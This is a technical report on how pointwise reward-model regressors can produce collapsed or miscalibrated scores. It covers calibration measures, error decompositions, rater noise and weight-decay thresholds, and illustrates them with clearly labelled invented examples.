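# Collapse and miscalibration in pointwise reward regression

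## What a pointwise reward regressor is and how its scores can fail

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Developers of language models use these scores where human judgement would be too slow or expensive, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the language model in training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy towards higher-scoring responses. The scores are also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, a language model writes N responses to one prompt and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the selected responses.

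A pointwise reward regressor is a reward model that learns to predict the numerical rating of one response at a time. Common sources of these ratings include people, automatic verifiers, and search procedures that estimate the value of a step in a solution (*Pointwise or Pairwise*, 2026). The model can fail by giving nearly the same score to every response, or by giving scores that vary but do not match the meanings defined by the rating scale. Few published reports describe a language-model regressor that gives a constant score, and most of the relevant evidence concerns other reward models or other regression tasks.

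### From text to score

A concrete case comes from the chip company NVIDIA, where Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected ratings of responses and trained regressors on them. They started from a pretrained language model, either Llama 3 70B or NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B. The model processes the prompt and the response as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments on which language models operate), and its final layer yields a vector for every token. The regressor keeps only the vector of the token that ends the response. These models work from left to right, so that is the position at which the prompt and the whole response have gone into the computation. A linear layer, often called the head, turns the vector into a number:

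$$r(x,y)=w^{\top}h(x,y)+c$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h(x,y)$ the last token's vector, $w$ a vector of learned weights and $c$ a learned constant. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives the same formula without $c$ for a reward model trained on comparisons, so the architecture is not specific to regression. In HelpSteer2 the head has five outputs, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each output has its own weights but uses the same vector. In the follow-up paper *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also trained a model with only a helpfulness output.

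Annotators rated each attribute from 0 to 4. On the helpfulness scale, a 4 means the response is extremely helpful and does just what the user wanted, and a 3 means it is mostly helpful with some room to improve. A 2 means it is partly helpful but misses the user's overall goal in some way. A 1 means it is borderline unhelpful but still slightly usable, and a 0 means it is useless. After filtering for agreement between raters, the dataset holds 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response. The regressor's target is a decimal number between 0 and 4, but a linear layer can output scores outside that range.

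Training minimises the mean squared error between the scores and the ratings $s_i$:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2$$

This loss is hard to interpret without the variance of the ratings. Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 has a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27, so a model that gave every response 2.87 would have a loss of about 1.61. Coherence has a mean of 3.64 and a standard deviation of 0.65, because most of the responses were coherent. A model that gave every response 3.64 for coherence would have a loss of about 0.42, which could look like a good result on a five-point scale.

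### The pairwise alternative

The most common reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. The Bradley-Terry model of such choices assigns each response a latent strength $e^{r}$ and sets the probability of choosing a response to its share of the two strengths. As Lambert shows, this share equals the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, and training minimises

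$$L_{BT}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss depends on the scores only through their difference. Wang and colleagues draw the practical consequence in the HelpSteer2 paper: adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the loss as it was, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. A regressor's scores should be comparable across prompts, since each of them is an estimate on a common scale. That is a real advantage of regression, but only if the estimates are right.

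In this report, a pairwise reward model is one that learns from preferences between responses, whatever input it takes after training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term only for models that take two responses together and output the better one. Under that definition, a Bradley-Terry model with a scalar head is pointwise, because it scores responses one at a time after training.

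### Collapse and miscalibration

In output collapse, the scores are nearly the same for all prompts and responses. This happens when $w$ is close to zero, which leaves only $c$, or when $w^{\top}h$ hardly changes across inputs. Feature collapse, in which the vectors $h$ lie along only a few directions, need not make the scores constant.

A model with within-prompt collapse gives different scores to responses to different prompts, but nearly the same score to every response to the same prompt. It may have learned that requests for poems usually lead to good ratings and requests for obscure facts to bad ones, without learning anything about the responses themselves. The reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to a single prompt, is then close to zero. As a result, best-of-N sampling amounts to picking at random, and a reinforcement learning method that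 compares responses to the same prompt has almost no score differences to learn from.

Miscalibration is a disagreement between the scores and the ratings that they stand for. A regressor is calibrated if, among the responses that receive a score $v$, the average rating is also $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,s \mid r=v\,]=v$$

Scores can violate this by being too high throughout, too extreme, or too closely bunched around the average. The last case, compression, is the easiest to confuse with collapse.

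### How to measure them

All the measures need held-out data, meaning rated responses that played no part in training. The spread ratio compares standard deviations:

$$S=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(r)}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}$$

A value of 0 is complete output collapse. The calibration slope $b$ and intercept $a$ come from an ordinary regression of the ratings on the scores, $s\approx a+b\,r$, which gives

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}=\frac{\rho}{S},\qquad a=\bar{s}-b\,\bar{r}$$

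with $\rho$ the correlation between scores and ratings. The slope should be 1 and the intercept 0. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too compressed, and a slope below 1 that they are too spread out.

The identity $b=\rho/S$ shows that a spread ratio below 1 is not in itself a fault. If scores correlate with ratings at 0.6, the slope is 1 exactly when the spread ratio is 0.6. Stretching the scores until they vary as much as the ratings would lower the slope to 0.6 and make the model overconfident.

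Slope and intercept are also standard tools in medical risk prediction, where the outcome is usually binary and a logistic regression replaces the straight line. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the ideal slope is again 1, and lower values mean that predictions are too extreme. Despite its name, the calibration slope does not fully measure calibration, because a model whose every score is one point too high still has a slope of 1. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

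Some reward models predict the probability that a response succeeds, for example that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. For these, the usual measure sorts the predictions into $K$ bins and compares, within each bin, the mean predicted probability $\bar{p}_k$ with the share of responses that in fact succeeded, $\bar{z}_k$:

$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_k-\bar{z}_k\bigr|$$

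where $n_k$ is the number of responses in bin $k$. Medical calibration plots rest on the same grouping; the protocol in *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, for instance, sorts patients into tenths by predicted risk.

### A worked example

The following ratings and scores are invented. Three prompts have two responses each, and three models score them on the HelpSteer2 scale.

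| Prompt | Response | Rating | Sound model | Constant model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.50 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

The ratings have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. For the binned error, a rating of 3 or 4 counts as a success, and the predicted probability is the score divided by 4. One bin holds predictions below 0.5 and the other holds the rest. Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts on which the better-rated response gets the strictly higher score.

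| Measure | Sound model | Constant model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Spread ratio | 0.96 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | undefined | 4 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | undefined | −6 |
| Binned calibration error | 0.17 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Ranking accuracy | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (all ties) | 3 of 3 |

The compressed model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores are badly wrong as ratings. The best response gets 2.5 instead of 4, and the useless one gets 1.5. A developer who kept only responses scoring at least 3 would keep none of the six. With the sound model's scores, the developer would keep exactly the three that deserved a 3 or a 4. Ranking accuracy does not measure this error, because it depends only on the order of the scores. RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues used to compare regression and Bradley-Terry models in HelpSteer2-Preference,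 has the same limitation. Each of its 2,985 tasks has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and a model passes by scoring the chosen response higher.

How much compression matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. For reinforcement learning with the HelpSteer2 regressor, Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. On the invented data, that step would fully correct the compressed model, because its scores are a linear function of the ratings, but no rescaling can help the constant model. The same team also developed SteerLM 2.0, a training method that converts each score into probabilities for the five rating levels, using a distribution centred on the score. With that method, a compressed score of 2.5 would leave very little probability on the correct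 rating of 4.

The constant model has the lowest binned error of the three because its implied probability is always 0.5 and half of the responses succeed. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses. The sound model's error of 0.17 comes from treating a rating as a probability: a predicted rating of 3.5 out of 4 does not mean that the response succeeds seven times in eight. The intercept is a guide to the average error only when the slope is close to 1. In medical work a negative intercept is a sign of overprediction, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* notes, but the compressed model has an intercept of −6 even though its average score is exactly right.

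Most of these measures don't detect within-prompt collapse. Suppose a fourth model gave each response the average rating for its prompt, so 3.5 twice, 2 twice and 0.5 twice. Its spread ratio would be 0.87, its slope 1, its intercept 0 and its mean squared error 0.5, less than half that of the compressed model, but it would give both responses to each prompt the same score. Computing the spread ratio from deviations around each prompt's mean reveals the problem, because the ratio is then 0.

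### Other failures with the same name

Song and colleagues (2023) use "reward collapse" for a different problem, in which a reward model trained on rankings of several responses to each prompt ends up giving every prompt the same distribution of scores. They found that this happens when training continues until the model fits the rankings fully. An open-ended request for a story should produce a smooth range of scores, and a question with one right answer should produce mostly high and low scores, but the ranking loss is the same for both kinds of prompt. Their remedy is a loss that varies with the prompt. Scores can still be widely spread within each prompt, so a model with this problem may show neither output collapse nor within-prompt collapse. Training with squared error against ratings also avoids the cause they identify, because the ratings specify where each response belongs on the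 scale.

The other usage of "collapse" concerns the policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes "distribution collapse", in which reinforcement learning that only maximises reward penalises a language model for any probability it places on responses short of the best, and the policy drifts towards a few repetitive, less fluent texts. This can happen even with a faultless reward model. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) applies the name "reward collapse" to a policy, in experiments that train models to reason more briefly. It defines collapse as average reasoning length falling below a set threshold, such as 500 tokens on the mathematics test MATH-500, while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive training steps. The reward in those runs combines correctness with bonuses and penalties for length, and the policy's answers collapse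 in length and accuracy.

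## Theory of squared error with noisy or uninformative ratings

A reward regressor can give narrow scores even when trained perfectly. The score that minimises squared error is the average of the ratings a response might receive, and these averages vary less than individual ratings. The results in this section are mathematical rather than from experiments on language models, and they hold for any regression with the same loss. Several of the works that prove them deal with share prices, insurance or robots.

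### The average rating minimises squared error

Two people can give the same response different ratings, so the rating $s$ is a random quantity even when the prompt $x$ and response $y$ are fixed. Write $m(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[s\mid x,y]$ for the average rating that the response would receive from many raters. If a model gives the response a score $r$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-s)^2\mid x,y\bigr]=(r-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(s\mid x,y)$$

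This follows from writing $r-s$ as $(r-m)+(m-s)$ and expanding the square. The cross term is $2(r-m)\,\mathbb{E}[m-s\mid x,y]$, which is zero by the definition of $m$. The variance on the right doesn't depend on the score, so the best score is $r=m$. For example, if half of the raters would give a response 4 and the other half 2, the best score is 3, although nobody would give it a 3. The expected squared error is then 1.

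*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses the same expansion for a different reward model. Its method learns a reward function for simulated robots from people's ratings of short clips, using the squared difference between the rank of a clip's predicted reward and its rating. With noisy ratings, the best prediction is again the average rating. Even if individual ratings often contradict the true order of the clips, the model will still recover that order unless the noise gives a worse clip a higher average than a better one.

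The result describes an ideal model. A real regressor may not be flexible enough to represent $m$, and it is trained on a finite sample in which most responses have only a few ratings.

### Splitting the error into three parts

The same algebra works when responses are grouped by their score instead of by their text. Let $g(r)=\mathbb{E}[s\mid r]$ be the average rating of the responses that receive the score $r$. Calibration, as defined earlier, means $g(r)=r$. Adding and subtracting $g(r)$ gives

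$$\mathbb{E}[(r-s)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(s)-\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g(r)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-g(r))^2\bigr]$$

The mean squared error equals the variance of the ratings, minus the variance that the scores explain, plus the squared calibration error. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) call these terms uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*. Since the scores cannot explain more variance than the ratings have, the mean squared error is never smaller than the squared calibration error, a bound that *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) also derives. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that the calibration term is itself the sum of the squared average bias and the miscalibration that remains after a constant shift removes that bias.

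Applied to the six invented ratings of the previous section, the split looks like this:

| Model | Variance of ratings | Variance explained | Squared calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.00 | 1.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Constant | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compressed | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Average for each prompt | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The compressed model has the second-largest error, but all of it is calibration error, so rescaling can correct it. The model's average score is right, so none of the error is bias.

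A constant prediction equal to the mean rating is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it explains none of the variance in the ratings. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states this for a forecaster who always predicts the overall mean, and whose loss therefore equals the uncertainty term. Fissler and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that assigns every client the same risk. The insurer's total can be right, but the figure doesn't help distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones.

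The split also matters when reading a training curve. Suppose a regressor for HelpSteer2 helpfulness starts with all its scores at 0. Its initial loss is the squared mean of the ratings plus their variance, $2.87^2+1.27^2$, or about 9.85. Moving every score to the mean rating lowers the loss by 84% without the model learning anything about how responses differ.

### Noise that averages out

Suppose that each rating is the average $m$ plus an error $\varepsilon$ whose mean is zero for every response. The errors do not change $m$, so they do not change the best scores. They do increase the variance of the ratings, and the best possible regressor has a spread ratio of

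$$S=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

For instance, let the ratings have a mean of 2.5, a signal variance of 0.25 (the variance of $m$ across responses) and a noise variance of 0.75. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 1, and the best predictor has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its spread ratio and its correlation with the ratings are both 0.5, so its calibration slope is 1. Its mean squared error is 0.75, compared with 1.00 for a constant prediction of 2.5.

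Averaging several independent ratings of each response divides the noise variance by the number of raters:

| Raters per response | SD of ratings | SD of best scores | Spread ratio | Mean squared error | Average score of responses rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.875 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.075 | 3.65 |

With three raters, the spread ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.71, but only because the ratings are less spread out. The best scores are the same in every row. Anyone comparing the spread ratios of two regressors needs to know how many ratings went into each target and how closely the raters agreed.

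Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a case of this effect in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. They applied large pretrained forecasting models to the hourly returns of 1,000 US shares and got almost flat predictions. The problem largely disappeared when they switched the target to the shares' trading volume, which is much easier to predict. They proved that after the best rescaling, the spread ratio of a forecast equals the absolute value of its correlation with the target. That correlation cannot exceed the square root of the predictable share of the variance, which is the limit in the formula above. For example, if the signal has 1% of the variance of the noise, the spread ratio is at most about 0.10.

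This explains flat scores only when the ratings are that hard to predict. A reward regressor trained well on noisy ratings should give scores in a narrow range but still rank responses about as well as the information in the text allows. Wan and colleagues found that the flat share forecasts also ranked the shares poorly, which they attribute partly to a separate cause, discussed below.

### Why a plot of scores against ratings misleads

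A natural check is to put the ratings on the horizontal axis, the scores on the vertical axis, and look for points along the diagonal. For the best predictor with one rater, the check appears to fail badly. If the average score is a linear function of the rating, as it is when signal and noise both follow normal distributions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]=2.5+0.25\,(s-2.5)$$

Responses rated 4 get 2.875 on average, and responses rated 1 get 2.125. The model seems to underrate good responses and overrate bad ones.

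Responses should be grouped by the model's score, because those that score 3 have an average rating of 3 and those that score 2 have an average rating of 2. Grouping them by rating makes the model look miscalibrated when it isn't. A rating of 4 is 1.5 above the mean, but three quarters of the variance in the ratings is noise, so most responses with a 4 were rated higher than they usually would be. On average, another rater would give them 2.875, which is what the model predicts. Fissler and colleagues recommend a reliability diagram, which plots the average outcome on the vertical axis against the prediction on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from errors in estimating the averages.

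Adjusting the scores based on the wrong plot increases the error. If a developer doubles each score's distance from 2.5 so that the scores spread as widely as the ratings, the mean squared error rises from 0.75 to 1.00, which is no better than predicting a constant. To make responses rated 4 score 4 on average, the developer would have to quadruple the original distances, which would raise the error to 3.00.

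### Missing information

Noise doesn't change $m$, but a lack of information does. A model can only predict the average rating given what it can extract from its input, and when it can extract less, that average varies less. Suppose that half of the responses to some programming prompts run correctly and every rater gives them a 4, while the other half fail and every rater gives them a 0. If the model cannot tell working code from broken code, its best prediction is 2 for all of these responses.

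The extreme case, in which the usable features have nothing to do with quality, appears as a lemma in Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*. CARMO is a method in which a language model writes criteria for each prompt before scoring the responses, and the lemma is part of the argument for it. Take a reward model that predicts the true reward $R$ from a single feature $F$, such as how many bullet points a response has:

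$$\hat{R}=\alpha F+\beta,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)},\qquad \beta=\mathbb{E}[R]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[F]$$

These coefficients minimise squared error. If $F$ is independent of $R$, the covariance is zero, so $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=\mathbb{E}[R]$. The model then predicts the mean reward for every response, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the reward. Gupta and colleagues extend the result to weighted sums of several features, each independent of the reward. They also prove that for any finite list of criteria, there is some reward that no weighted sum of them predicts better than a constant. This theorem does not show that human ratings resemble such a reward, and Gupta and colleagues present their theorems as insight into how these models fail, not as a refutation of the models' performance in practice.

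The lemma covers linear models, and a language model is not linear in its text. For example, a dataset might give high ratings to long essays and short factual answers, with all four combinations of prompt type and length equally common. Neither length nor prompt type predicts the rating on its own, and no weighted sum of the two does either, but a network that computes whether the length suits the prompt could predict the ratings perfectly. The lemma therefore applies to a reward regressor's head and not to the whole network. If no entry of the last token's vector $h$ correlates with the ratings, the best head has $w=0$ and $c$ equal to the mean rating, which is complete output collapse.

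A milder version produces within-prompt collapse. If a model extracts useful information from the prompt but none from the response, the best score is the average rating for the prompt, as in the last row of the table of error terms.

Imperfect models with the same squared error can also differ in how well they rank responses to the same prompt. Wan and colleagues constructed forecasts for two series at a time, all with a squared error of 1.40. The average correlation between forecasts and outcomes across the two series ranged from 0.371 to 0.032. For a pair, this correlation is either 1 or −1, so those averages mean the pair was ranked correctly about 69% and 52% of the time. If the two series stand for two responses to one prompt, two regressors with identical losses could differ by that much in ranking accuracy. The ideal regressor avoids this problem because it ranks responses by their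 true averages.

Noise and missing information look the same in a dataset with one rating per response, because both appear as variance that the scores don't explain. Averaging repeated ratings of each response can separate them. As the number of raters grows, the error due to noise shrinks towards zero, while the error due to missing information remains. In the programming example, averaging a hundred ratings per response would not reduce the error at all.

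### Careless ratings and the ends of the scale

Some raters don't read the response, or click at random. Suppose that this happens in a share $p$ of cases, and that the careless ratings have a mean of $\mu_0$ whatever the response. The average rating becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid x,y]=(1-p)\,m(x,y)+p\,\mu_0$$

where $m$ now stands for the average among careful raters. Every difference between two responses shrinks by the factor $1-p$. If a fifth of the ratings are careless and spread evenly over the HelpSteer2 scale, then $\mu_0=2$. A response that deserves a 4 gets 3.6 on average, and one that deserves a 0 gets 0.4.

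The best regressor still ranks the responses in the same order, but its scores are compressed relative to careful ratings, with a calibration slope of $1/(1-p)$, or 1.25 in this example. On held-out ratings from the same careless pool, the slope is 1, so a developer can detect the compression only with a test set whose ratings are more careful than the training ratings.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, work with the corresponding formula for pointwise reward models that learn from binary labels, such as likes. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a good response gets a bad label, and $\nu$ the probability that a bad response gets a good one. Then

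$$P(\text{good label})=(1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{good response})+\nu$$

If careless raters approve at a fixed rate, $\mu+\nu$ is the share of careless labels, and the shrinkage factor is again $1-p$.

Pan and colleagues argue that in practice the error rates differ between responses. Raters will mostly agree that a response got an explicit instruction wrong, but they may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy. Uneven error rates can change the order of responses' scores as well as their spread. For example, if a response has a 90% chance of being good, and its raters miss good responses 40% of the time but never approve bad ones, it gets a good label 54% of the time. It then ranks below a response with a 70% chance of being good and no labelling errors. Given both error rates, one can invert the formula to recover the true probability. The rates generally can't be estimated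 from noisy labels alone, so Pan and colleagues also use a small set of clean labels.

The limits of a rating scale have a similar effect even when raters are careful. Suppose a rater using a scale from 0 to 4 is one point too high in 20% of cases and one point too low in another 20%, except where the scale doesn't allow it. For a response that deserves a 2, the errors cancel. A response that deserves a 4 can only be rated too low, so it averages 3.8, and one that deserves a 0 averages 0.2. Average ratings shift inward at the ends of the scale but not in the middle, so a single slope does not describe the effect well. With binary labels, every response is at one end of the scale, so every error shifts the average inward.

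### Absolute error can make a constant optimal

A constant score minimizes squared error only if the average rating is the same for every input. A constant score can minimize absolute error, $|r-s|$, even when the averages differ widely, because the best score for each input is the median rating rather than the mean.

Suppose that a share $q > 1/2$ of a response's ratings equal $v$. Moving the score a distance $d$ away from $v$ increases the absolute error by $d$ on those ratings and reduces it by at most $d$ on each of the others. The expected absolute error rises by at least $(2q-1)\,d$, so $v$ is the only score that minimizes it. If more than half of the ratings equal the same $v$ at every input, the best regressor predicts $v$ for every input.

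Suppose raters score two responses from 0 to 4. For the first, 90% give a 4 and the rest a 3. For the second, 55% give a 4 and the rest a 0. The average ratings are 3.9 and 2.2, and a regressor trained with squared error would keep its predictions for the two responses far apart. A regressor trained with absolute error should predict 4 for both, which is also miscalibrated because both averages are below 4.

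The attributes to check are those on which most responses do well. Coherence in HelpSteer2, for example, has a mean rating of 3.64. If whole-number ratings from 0 to 4 have that mean, at least 64% of them must be 4. That alone does not make a constant prediction optimal, because the condition has to hold for each response separately. HelpSteer2 also uses squared error and combines several raters per response. Averaging helps because, with three raters for each of the two invented responses, the medians of the averaged ratings differ (4 and about 2.67).

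When ratings don't pile up in this way, the choice of loss may matter little. Wan and colleagues show that the mean and the median coincide when the noise is symmetric, so absolute error gives the same narrow forecasts as squared error.

### Small samples favour further shrinkage

Everything so far concerns the best possible predictor. A regressor trained on a limited number of noisy ratings differs from that predictor by some estimation error, which pulling its scores towards the mean can reduce.

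Return to the example with a signal variance of 0.25 and one rater per response. Suppose that training produces scores equal to $m$ plus an estimation error, which has a mean of zero, a variance of $\tau^2$ and no correlation with $m$. The multiplier on each score's distance from the mean that gives the smallest squared error is

$$k=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\tau^2}$$

This multiplier is also the calibration slope of the unshrunk scores. If $\tau^2$ is 0.25, the raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 and a slope of 0.5, so they are too spread out. Their squared error on new ratings is 1.00, the same as a constant's. Halving their distances from the mean changes the standard deviation to 0.35, the slope to 1 and the error to 0.875. The best scores from this sample are therefore less spread out than the ideal predictor's, which have half the spread of the ratings. If more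 data cut $\tau^2$ to 0.025, the multiplier would be 0.91 and the shrunk scores would have a standard deviation of 0.48.

Shrinkage reduces squared error for similar reasons when a model's verdicts are unreliable. Suppose a judge has to rate arguments as 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time in each direction. Answering 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.20, while answering 0.2 or 0.8 gives 0.16 with the same verdicts. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) compared expert ratings of philosophical critiques with ratings from prompted language models, which are not trained regressors. They warn that calibration significantly affects some metrics and that models may need recalibrating before a comparison.

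In training, shrinkage usually comes from a penalty on model complexity, such as weight decay. Fissler and colleagues explain that such a penalty makes the fitted model depend less on its particular sample, and that the penalty's strength should fall to zero as the sample grows. Otherwise, the estimates may not approach the ideal predictor, however many ratings are available. A penalty that suits a few thousand ratings can therefore compress the scores of a model trained on a million.

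## Theory of weight decay and the constant score

Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero, and a strong enough pull can make a regressor predict the same value for every input. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) derived the exact threshold at which this happens in a simplified network, which depends on how much the training labels vary. The evidence in this section comes from mathematics and from regression tasks such as robot control and age estimation, not from reward models.

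### The unconstrained feature model

A real network computes the last-layer vector $h$ from its input. The unconstrained feature model leaves that computation out and lets the optimiser choose any vector it likes for each training example. The justification is that a large enough network can map its training examples to almost any set of vectors. For a regressor with one output, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(w^{\top}h_i+b_0-s_i\bigr)^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|w\|^2$$

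The first term is half the mean squared error. The second penalises long feature vectors and is a proxy for weight decay on all the layers below the head. The third is weight decay on the head. Here $b_0$ is the head's learned constant, because $c$ now stands for the product of the two penalty coefficients, $c=\lambda_W\lambda_H$, as in the paper.

Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the training ratings and $\bar{s}$ their mean. For one output, Theorem 4.1 of Andriopoulos and colleagues implies that the optimal scores are

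$$r_i=\bar{s}+k\,(s_i-\bar{s}),\qquad k=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{\sqrt{c}}{\sigma_s}\Bigr)$$

If $c$ is greater than $\sigma_s^2$, the only optimum has $w=0$, every $h_i=0$ and $b_0=\bar{s}$. The model then gives every response the mean rating, which is complete output collapse. If $c$ is below this threshold, the scores keep the order of the ratings, but their distances from the mean shrink by the factor $k$.

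A short calculation shows why there is a threshold at all. Let $z_i=w^{\top}h_i$ be the amount by which score $i$ differs from $b_0$. The shortest vector $h_i$ that produces a given $z_i$ lies along $w$ and has length $|z_i|/\|w\|$. A longer $w$ therefore allows shorter features, and the cheapest compromise makes the two penalties equal. Their sum is then $\sqrt{c}$ times the standard deviation of the scores. With $z_i=k(s_i-\bar{s})$, the whole loss becomes

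$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)^2\sigma_s^2+\sqrt{c}\,k\,\sigma_s$$

When the score is constant, a small increase in $k$ reduces the error term at a rate of $\sigma_s^2$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\sqrt{c}\,\sigma_s$. If $\sqrt{c}$ is larger than $\sigma_s$, even the first step away from the constant raises the penalty by more than it reduces the error term.

A penalty on the head alone doesn't have this effect. If a developer freezes the language model and trains only $w$, the penalty grows with the square of the spread, so it is negligible when the spread is near zero. The head's weights then shrink, but they reach zero only if the features have no linear relation to the ratings. The threshold appears because the loss penalises both factors of the product $w^{\top}h$.

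The theorem also rules out bad local minima. Below the threshold, the gradient still vanishes at the constant solution with $w=0$ and all $h_i=0$, but this point is a saddle, so the loss falls in some direction. Training could slow down near it, but the model has no basin where training would get stuck at a constant score.

This shrinkage raises the calibration slope on the training data to $1/k$, whereas shrinkage due to noisy ratings leaves the slope at 1. The penalised model's scores also correlate perfectly with the training ratings, including their noise, because the features can fit anything. The formula therefore applies only to training scores, not to held-out responses.

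### Why the label scale matters

The threshold compares the penalties with the variance of the labels, so changing the units of the labels changes the result. Suppose, for illustration, that $\sqrt{c}=0.2$. The table shows two uncorrelated attributes on their original scale from 0 to 4 and after a developer divides them by 4 to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label scale | SD of labels | Share of spread kept | Slope on training ratings | Mean squared error in original units |
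|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.00 | 80% | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 5 | 0.64 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.60 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0% | undefined | 0.36 |

Dividing the labels by 4 has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 16. Multiplying the scores by 4 after training restores the units but not the lost spread. Linear recalibration could still repair the first attribute, but not the second, whose score has become constant. HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.65, are close to the second case.

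Andriopoulos, Basnet and colleagues (2025) used the same model in *Neural Multivariate Regression* to derive a rule for when to standardise labels. When $c$ is below the threshold, the training error is $c$, whatever the variance of the labels, $\sigma_s^2$. If a developer rescales the labels to a variance of 1 and converts the predictions back, the error is $c\,\sigma_s^2$ (for $c$ below 1). Standardising should therefore reduce the training error when the original variance is below 1 and increase it when the original variance is above 1.

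They tested the rule on three simulated robots, where the average variance of the targets was 0.011, 0.345 and 0.371, and on a driving task, where it was about 105. The networks used ordinary weight decay on all their parameters, with values from 0.00001 to 0.1. As predicted, standardising reduced the training error on the robot tasks and increased it on the driving task. However, the theory tended to underestimate the networks' actual training errors, so it is more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

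By this rule, regression on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings would do slightly better with the ratings left unstandardised on their original scale, where their variance is 1.61. On a scale from 0 to 1 their variance is 0.10, and standardising would help. The rule assumes the same penalties before and after standardising, so a developer who tunes weight decay separately for each label scale could remove the difference.

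### Several attributes at once

When a regressor has several outputs, they share features, so the threshold applies to independent directions of variation in the labels. If the attributes are uncorrelated, these directions are the attributes themselves, which is why the second attribute in the table vanishes entirely.

An attribute whose standard deviation is below the threshold can still keep some of its spread if it is correlated with a more variable one. Suppose that the two attributes on the 0 to 1 scale have a correlation of 0.8, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.15 as before. Most of their variation is then along one shared direction, which has a standard deviation of about 0.28 and exceeds the threshold of 0.2. The other direction has a standard deviation of 0.08 and disappears. The first attribute keeps 28% of its spread and the second keeps 25%. If they were treated separately,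 the first would keep 20% and the second nothing. However, the two scores are now perfectly correlated, so the second adds no information to the first.

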